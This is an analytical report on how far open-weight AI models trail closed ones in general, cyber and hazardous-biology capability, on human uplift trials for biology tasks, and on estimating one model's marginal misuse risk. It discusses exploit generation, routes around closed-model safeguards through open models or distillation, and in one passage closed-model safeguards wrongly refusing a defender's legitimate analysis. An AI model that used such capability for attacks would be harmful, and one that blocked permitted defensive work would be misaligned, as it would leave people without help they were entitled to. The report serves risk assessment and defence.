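D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date by which any closed model had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' general index. Its lag is 3.4 months, the time from when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level to GLM-5.2's release. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but its nine-point lead doesn't affect the lag.

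A lag therefore measures how long open models took to match earlier closed models. It doesn't change on the day a closed developer releases a better model, however big the improvement. It grows only if open developers then take longer to catch up.

The rule is also sensitive to noise. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by November 18, 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the 90% interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. With a score of 148.4, it would have been more than eight months behind, because GPT-5 had been ahead of that score since August 2025. With a score of 159.3, it would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) and might have had no lag.

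Those extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because some errors, such as a wrong estimate of a test's difficulty, move many models' scores together. Epoch AI (2026) accounts for this by resampling the benchmark results many times, refitting the index each time and comparing the two models within each refit. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. Epoch AI repeated this for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using the best open model available that day, and found an average lag of four months.

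The 5% rule is lenient. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap would be six months. Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8 (90% interval 7 to 11). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore support a gap of four months, six months or more than eight, depending on how it is measured.

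The measured lag also depends on whether the analyst takes it on release day or averages it over time. Until someone releases a better open model, the lag grows by a day every day. Release-day lags leave out this growth, so they are usually shorter than an average calculated by the same matching rule.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It fitted its scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). CAISI used the simplest version of item response theory, in which every task has the same slope.

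DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The earlier American model with the closest score to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, from August 2025.

DeepSeek's own results were very different. On the benchmarks it chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results help explain the difference. On three mathematics tests and GPQA, V4 Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6 and sometimes ahead. But it was far behind on two tests that CAISI kept private, scoring 46% against 63% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 60% on translating software between programming languages. It also scored 32% against 46% on hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure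 from a subset of the tasks.

CAISI's eight months is the more credible figure, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warned that the gap could look too large because people often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on hardware it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

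### GLM-5.2 and the British estimate

GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026 by Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was closer to the frontier by CAISI's methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, from six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's, from four months earlier. CAISI fitted a separate scale for each comparison. Z.ai had described the model as falling between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

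Britain's AISI reached a similar figure for cyber with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months. Each end of that range comes from a different test, so it is not a margin of error.

The four-month gap comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest typically require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty. The seven-month gap comes from "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled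 because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long project.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the distinction. The security company placed GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model solved none of the long attack scenarios. It often completed the scouting or an early break-in and then failed to carry that progress through the remaining steps.

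AISI also reports that the cyber gap has narrowed. It was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A late 2025 test by CAISI, an American body, is consistent with that earlier range. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was still behind Claude Opus 4 on agentic hacking and programming, which implies a lag of at least five and a half months on those tasks. It is unclear whether the narrowing has continued. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. That could mean the gap has widened again, or only that the index uses different tests.

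### Why the answers differ

Two open models have enough estimates to show how much the method matters.

| Open model | Who estimated | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network | None; below Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 months or more |
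| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Estimates of the gap differ mostly because they use different tests. Open models look closest to closed ones on public benchmarks and short tasks, and furthest behind on private tests and long projects. Changing a single test can reverse the order. In CAISI's 2025 results, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% on one hacking test, against 46.9% for the closed Claude Opus 4, but 42.2% against 66.7% on another.

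Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four months in general capability, while CAISI estimates eight. Epoch AI's figure is shorter partly because its matching rule is lenient and partly because its index relies on public benchmarks, which it acknowledges probably understates the gap. It also points out that closed developers don't always release their best models, and its estimate can't count unreleased ones. Its estimates for narrower subjects are longer. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

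Comparing models at equal token limits doesn't account for differences in price. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times. Extra runs help in hacking because a successful attack is usually easy to recognise, so a comparison at equal cost might show a smaller gap between open and closed models. AISI also made no special effort to tune the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

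A model's cyber lag can differ from its general lag. One proposed reason, described by The Decoder, is that Kimi K3 learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied data would contain few answers to them, leaving Kimi K3 weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest. An American official has accused Moonshot of distillation, but this remains an allegation. Not all open models lag further in cyber, since GLM-5.2's lag on CAISI's tests was shorter for cyber than overall.

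A developer can also create the difference deliberately. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by December 2026, the general lag of the newest open models ranged from 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so the 93-day figure probably understates how far behind the model is on hacking.

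### Why there is no established lag for hazardous biology

None of these figures measures a lag in hazardous biology. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. CAISI's overall scale includes general science tests, but the leading models' scores on them are too close together to show a lag. On FrontierScience, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, slightly above Opus 4.6 at 72% and not far below GPT-5.5 at 79%. It would have almost no lag by that test alone, but the test doesn't cover the practical virology that VCT does. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it graded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct.

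Refusals make the lag between open and closed models especially hard to calculate, because it depends on when a closed model first reached a given score. Suppose an open model released in mid-July 2026 scored 56.2% on MBCT, SecureBio's test of routine laboratory techniques. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which got the same score, less than three months earlier. But Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, refused more than half of the questions and scored higher than 56.2% on those it answered. If its refusal-corrected score counts, the lag is almost 14 months.

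To settle this, evaluators would need to run the same version of each test on helpful-only versions of many past closed models. Several companies would have to supply those versions, for models going back a year or more.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models on cyber and biology tasks. This is the only published estimate found that covers biology, but it is rough. It gives no separate figure for biology, and one of the closed models, Opus 4.7, refused too often to finish the cyber test.

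The other comparison comes from *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, but it still scored below o3, a closed model released that April. On those tests, gpt-oss was therefore at least three and a half months behind closed models. This estimate covers only one model and is now old.

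A reasonable guess is that open models lag closed models by several months in biology. The best open models score close to GPT-5.5 on written biology tests, so a lag of several years is very unlikely. The biology lag could be shorter than the cyber lag, since much biological knowledge is in published papers that any developer can use. If distillation helps open models catch up, the lag could be longer, because Anthropic's filters block hazardous biology as well as hacking.

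### Time to prepare, or a limit on safeguards

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards. By this reasoning, a lag of four to seven months is useful but short.

How useful a lead of several months is depends on how quickly defenders can act. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Defenders had only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and the lead at the frontier would not have given them more. Papadatos of SaferAI similarly told The Next Web that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs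 can. Biological defences such as new vaccines usually take longer, so a few months would probably be enough for only the quickest measures, such as updating the software that screens DNA orders.

Open models also help defenders. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its analysis as an attack. The preparation argument assumes that defenders can use the closed models, but the safeguards made that difficult in this case.

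A short lag also limits what closed models' safeguards can achieve. If the lag is four months, someone whom a closed model refuses in July can expect to download an equally capable open model by November. From then on, the closed model's safeguards restrict access only to capabilities that the open model lacks.

That remaining part can still be large. In the July tests, it included taking full control of the ExploitBench targets, and it has probably grown since. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which took five months to build, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. AISI plans to test other companies' models on it, but there is no result for an open model yet. For attacks on small, poorly defended networks, however, Kimi K3 already offers some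 of the same help without the safeguards.

Open developers can lengthen the lag by holding back their weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 while it tested the model's hacking ability. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's improvement in hacking came entirely from further training of GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another group with enough data, skill and computing power could in principle have made similar gains without waiting for Z.ai. A lag calculated from official releases may therefore overstate how long defenders have to prepare.

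## Does a higher score mean more help to a person?

A lead of several months is useful to defenders only if the better model also gives its user more help. Test scores can't show this, because models are tested without a user. Measuring it requires trials with people, and the results of the two largest, both published in 2026, seem to conflict. Novices with language models did about as well as novices with only the internet in the laboratory trial, but several times better in the trial of computer-based biology tasks.

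### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

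The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to decide which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The five tasks represented the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without models (6.6%).

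The other results look somewhat better for the models. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rate narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among the people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA.

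Few people completed the tasks, so after the trial the team fitted a statistical model that pooled all five and allowed for differences between people. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that access helps at all. This analysis uses far more of the data than the main measure does, but depends on more assumptions.

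### What a trial of this size could detect

The near-tie on the main measure is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two participants succeeding by chance can change the result. With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

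The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27% in the companion study described in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

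Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase to 12%.

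The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. If models had raised the success rate to the planned 40%, about 31 people in that group would have finished instead of four. But a moderate effect is still quite possible, and the trial tested only models from mid-2025.

The results of trials like this will usually lag behind the current models. One of the people who set up this trial wrote that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that finding people to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than cost (METR, 2026). The results appeared six months after the last session.

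### Novices on computer-based tasks

The other trial, by Scale AI and SecureBio, took place entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of tasks, including SecureBio's virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy took the written tests over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer coding and design tasks. Most did one task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

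Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too, because adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase, still a very large gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Novices with models also beat the experts' average on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

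Yet the models often did better without the person.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% at best | Not given |

On the molecular biology test, people with models got about half as many questions right as models did alone. They were getting worse answers from the models, rejecting good ones, or probably both. About 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

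Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, is the clearest case of people improving on the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. But a few participants found questions from this test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, and the result isn't strong evidence.

The models didn't help on one of the eight sets, a long virology design exercise. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone had received the key published paper, which probably left the models with little to add. Uplift depends on what else people have to work with, so the same models might have helped a good deal if the novices had needed to find that paper themselves.

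Only ten people took the study's written tests, which limits how much the results can show. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

### How both results can hold

The trials' results probably differ because a written test ends with a correct answer, while in a laboratory the person still has to carry it out by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, because participants in both trials could use o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

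Comparing the two headline ratios also exaggerates the difference. In the laboratory, 55.3% of people could grow the cells without a model, so even perfect help could have multiplied that rate by only 1.8. Odds ratios don't have this limit, and they show that models multiplied the odds of growing cells by about 1.8 and the odds of success on the computer-based tasks by about 4.2. The models still appear to have helped less in the laboratory, but the difference is smaller than comparing "no effect" with "four times" suggests.

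The laboratory trial's main measure also required success on several tasks in a row. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, and a model raises this to 48%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 11.1%. That would be a meaningful increase, but a trial with 153 people would probably not detect it.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Many people attribute the laboratory result to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, because delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compiled an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, similarly argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that access to technology is not the main barrier.

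Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things. People who had models came to think less of them, while people who didn't increasingly believed one would have helped. But the trial's designers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one.

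*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial's transcripts and notebooks. It focuses on assembling DNA, the only one of the five tasks on which the group with models had the lower success rate. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A capable model should be able to help with both choices, since neither involves working by hand.

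Fewer people failed at the bench than the original analysis suggested, because many had used the wrong pieces. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right pieces. But many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong ones and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

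More people went wrong in choosing what to do (31) than in doing it (17), which is good evidence against blaming the result on hands-on skill alone. But most of those who had the right pieces and the right method still failed, so hands-on skill may matter too. If the 31 who chose wrongly had received perfect advice and then succeeded at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, and about 35 of the 60 would still have failed. The real number of successes would probably be lower, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench.

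Some of the wrong choices were not the model's fault alone, because a model can identify the right pieces only if the user gives it the relevant information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than newer models do. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. More uplift seems likely in planning, but improvements in written advice would do less for someone who keeps contaminating their cells. Laboratory robots could eventually take over some of the handwork. Liu and colleagues, for example, had a model program a robot to assemble DNA.

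### What would validate a ranking

Neither trial can show whether a model with a higher score gives more help. Participants in both could switch between several models, so the results reflect access to the whole set rather than to any one model. To test a ranking, researchers would need to choose several models with clearly different scores and randomly assign comparable people to use one of them or no model. Everyone would need the same task, training and time, and every model the same safeguards setting. If the ranking is valid, the groups with higher-scoring models should do better.

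No laboratory trial appears to have tested whether models with higher scores help people more. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier uplift studies usually tested one model at a time, some with only 8 to 10 people. A few written planning exercises have given different models to different groups, but they were too small to rank the models by how much they helped.

The main obstacle is the number of people a trial would need. If 40% of people succeed with one model and 50% with a better one, a trial would need almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of three models and a control group would therefore need about 1,500 people, ten times as many as Active Site recruited. Testing more models would also give stronger evidence, because the order of the scores and the order of the uplift would match by luck one time in six with three models,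 but only one time in 120 with five.

Researchers could make such a trial more manageable by recording how far each person gets instead of only whether they finish, as Hong and colleagues did in their later analysis. They could also start with computer-based tasks, where one person can answer many questions and use a different model for each. This would be much cheaper and would show whether scores predict help with planning, but not whether they predict help with laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA assembly, acknowledges the same limitation.

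Even a successful trial would validate the ranking for only one kind of task. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra explains that the risk from start to finish is very hard to test, so evaluators rely on tests of particular stages.

There is also a reasonable argument against waiting for trials. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) summarises the case that evaluators can repeat a written test for every new model, even before its release, and that missing a real danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm. This gives developers a good reason to act on a high score before anyone has run a trial, but it doesn't show that a five-point lead on the test means more help for a user.

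### Do score and help rise together?

Over a wide enough range, a higher score probably does mean more help. A model that scores no better than chance can't offer much useful advice, and the newer models' better choices of DNA pieces would have removed a real obstacle. But the relationship is unlikely to be linear.

One reason is that many projects have thresholds. Suppose a task needs ten independent pieces of advice to all be right, and 40% of people can then do the hands-on work.

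| Share of advice that is right | Chance that all ten pieces are right | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 35% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |

Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds 22. After that, there is almost nothing left to gain unless people's hands-on skills improve. If 14% of people would succeed with only the internet, the 90% model provides no uplift and the 80% model makes its users less likely to succeed. In real projects, mistakes matter less because people can retry. Active Site's participants had unlimited attempts and could usually get their DNA results within a day. Such feedback lets people recover from some bad advice, so it should make the thresholds less sharp.

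A higher-scoring model can also help a person less because users can't always tell when a model is wrong. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 questions right, but its mistakes are easy to notice, and its user corrects 20 of them. Model B gets 60 right, but its mistakes are so plausible that its user corrects only five. A's user ends up with 70 correct answers and B's user with 65. Novices seem especially prone to this problem. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models were right only about 45% of the time when they reported being completely confident.

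Two models with equal scores could also differ in how well they handle a novice's questions. Test questions include the relevant details, but a novice may leave out one the model needs. A test could measure this difference by asking each question twice, once as an expert would and once as a novice would. The drop in score from the expert version to the novice version might predict uplift for novices better than the expert version's score does.

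Experts should get more out of the same model than novices, because they can ask more precise questions, recognise bad advice and carry out good advice. But they also already know much of what it would tell them. Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI systems while the novices in their trial gained so little. Nobody appears to have run a comparable laboratory trial with experts, so it is unclear whether expertise increases or reduces the benefit overall.

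The most useful model for a novice may therefore not be the most useful one for an expert. A novice might gain most from a model that is reliable on routine techniques and handles vague questions well. Gains in rare specialist knowledge would hardly matter to someone who can't yet keep cells alive, but that knowledge could be the only thing an experienced virologist lacks. MBCT, SecureBio's test of routine techniques, is probably a better guide to how much a model would help a novice, and World Class Biology to how much it would help an expert, but no trial has checked either.

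## What does a ranking say about the marginal risk of one model?

A model can give its users a lot of help and still add little risk, because they might have got the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk of intentional misuse that society faces because of them, compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other reference point. The same idea works for any single model:

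marginal risk = risk with the new model available − risk without it

Risk here means the expected harm over some period, such as a year. Only one of the two situations, with the model or without it, ever happens, so analysts always have to estimate the other. Marginal risk can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate into six steps. The analyst names the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The remaining steps are to look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could respond to it, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, six were incomplete. Those six didn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. In biology, for example, a model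 may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but the same information may be on the public internet. Someone who sees only the model's answer will probably be more alarmed than someone who compares it with a web search.

The six steps can lead to very different conclusions. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. Their conclusion about software flaws is now out of date, since open models can turn known flaws into working attacks. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which was not true for Hugging Face in 2026.

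### Whether risk rises, and by how much

A ranking can stand in for part of this analysis if misusers always take the best model they can reach. Suppose h(s) is the risk when the best model within their reach scores s. Then:

marginal risk = h(the higher of the new score and the old best) − h(the old best)

If the new model scores below the old best, the two terms are equal and the marginal risk is zero. Under this assumption, a model in fourth place adds no risk, even if its score is high. If the new model scores above the old best, the marginal risk is positive as long as h keeps rising.

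The size of the increase depends on h, whose shape is unknown. Suppose the old best model scores 50 and a new one scores 55. The table gives three invented relationships between score and the yearly chance of a successful attack.

| Assumed relationship | Chance at 50 | Chance at 55 | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises steadily | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points |
| Risk jumps between 50 and 55 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
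| Risk jumps only above 60 | 1.0% | 1.0% | None |

The ranking is the same in every row, so it can't show which row is closest to the truth.

Past attacks are too rare to show how much risk one model adds. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, according to Transformer. Experts also disagree about which obstacles stop most attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than it might have because the cult handled the release badly. Most biology tests cover design and laboratory work. If attackers usually fail at planning and logistics, a model could add a lot of risk through skills that those tests don't measure.

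Epoch AI considers poor results on the common biology tests a good sign that a model adds very little risk, but finds high scores very ambiguous. A ranking is therefore more useful for identifying low-risk models near the bottom than for judging the risk of those at the top.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes using past human trials to fit a formula that predicts a model's uplift from its benchmark scores. It would measure uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. With this formula, developers could estimate a new model's uplift in a day and save human trials for the worrying cases. But fitting it would require results from comparable trials of many different models, and these results don't exist yet.

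Even a reliable formula of this kind would not give the marginal risk. A ratio of five could mean that people's success rate rises from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%, and the second increase is ten times as large. The ratio also leaves out how many people try, how often defenders stop them and how much damage a success would do. Because Vaccaro and colleagues compare people who have a model with people who have only conventional tools, two equally good models would get the same ratio even if the second didn't help people do anything they couldn't already do with the first.

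### When a lower-ranked model adds risk

People can use more than one model. Suppose the best open model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a new one answers 60, including 12 that the first model gets wrong. Someone who uses both and can recognise a right answer can get 82, so the new model adds 12 correct answers despite ranking second. This is most likely when the models' developers have filtered different topics out of their training data, and evaluators could check for it if they had each model's results for every question.

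A language model can also make other tools more dangerous. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to start running specialised biology tools for people and explaining the results in ordinary language. ABLE tests this skill. An agent that has it could add risk even if it knows less biology than other agents.

Access and price matter as well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller can run on a machine with 16. Someone who has only an ordinary computer, and doesn't want a hosting company to see their requests, may be able to use only the smaller model, so only that model's score matters in their case.

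A cheap model also lets an attacker make more attempts. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI calculated that its open model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention, so the low price would help much less.

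Because of safeguards, a model that ranks lower on hazardous knowledge can add more risk than one that ranks higher. Suppose a closed model would score 70 with its safeguards off, but it refuses so many hazardous requests that it helps a typical misuser no more than a model scoring 40 would. The best existing open model scores 50. A new open model that scores 55 ranks 15 points behind the closed one on knowledge, but it raises the best help this misuser can get from 50 to 55. Someone who can get around the closed model's safeguards already has help equivalent to a score of 70 and gains nothing from the new release.

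The marginal risk is the total over all these people, so the most relevant ranking compares models by what each kind of misuser can actually obtain from them. Refusal rates are only a rough guide to this, because safeguards can fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe and recommend examining how well its defences work.

### The baseline decides the answer

"Without the new model" can describe several situations. Suppose a new open model scores 55. The best existing open model scores 52, the best closed model scores 65 with its safeguards off, and a person with only the internet does about as well as a model that scores 20.

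| Baseline | Baseline score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20 | 35 points |
| Best open-weight model | 52 | 3 points |
| Best model of any kind | 65 | Nothing |

Two people could do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether this release is harmless or a huge increase in dangerous capability, if they compared it with different baselines. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier policy brief that recommended measuring the risk of open models relative to closed models or to older technologies. In this example, the increase is either zero or 35 points, depending on which baseline is used.

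The internet-only baseline measures how much language models as a whole have changed what people can do, but not how much one more model changes it. Most uplift trials use this baseline, including Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold increase. Epoch AI pointed out that this would require a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scoring allowed more than 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. As in the laboratory trial, a high baseline limits how large the ratio can be.

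The best open-weight model is usually the right baseline for deciding whether to release a model's weights, because it will stay available whatever its developer does later. The best closed model is a less reliable baseline because its developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it. If that happened a few months after the release, an open model that had seemed to add no risk would then add a great deal.

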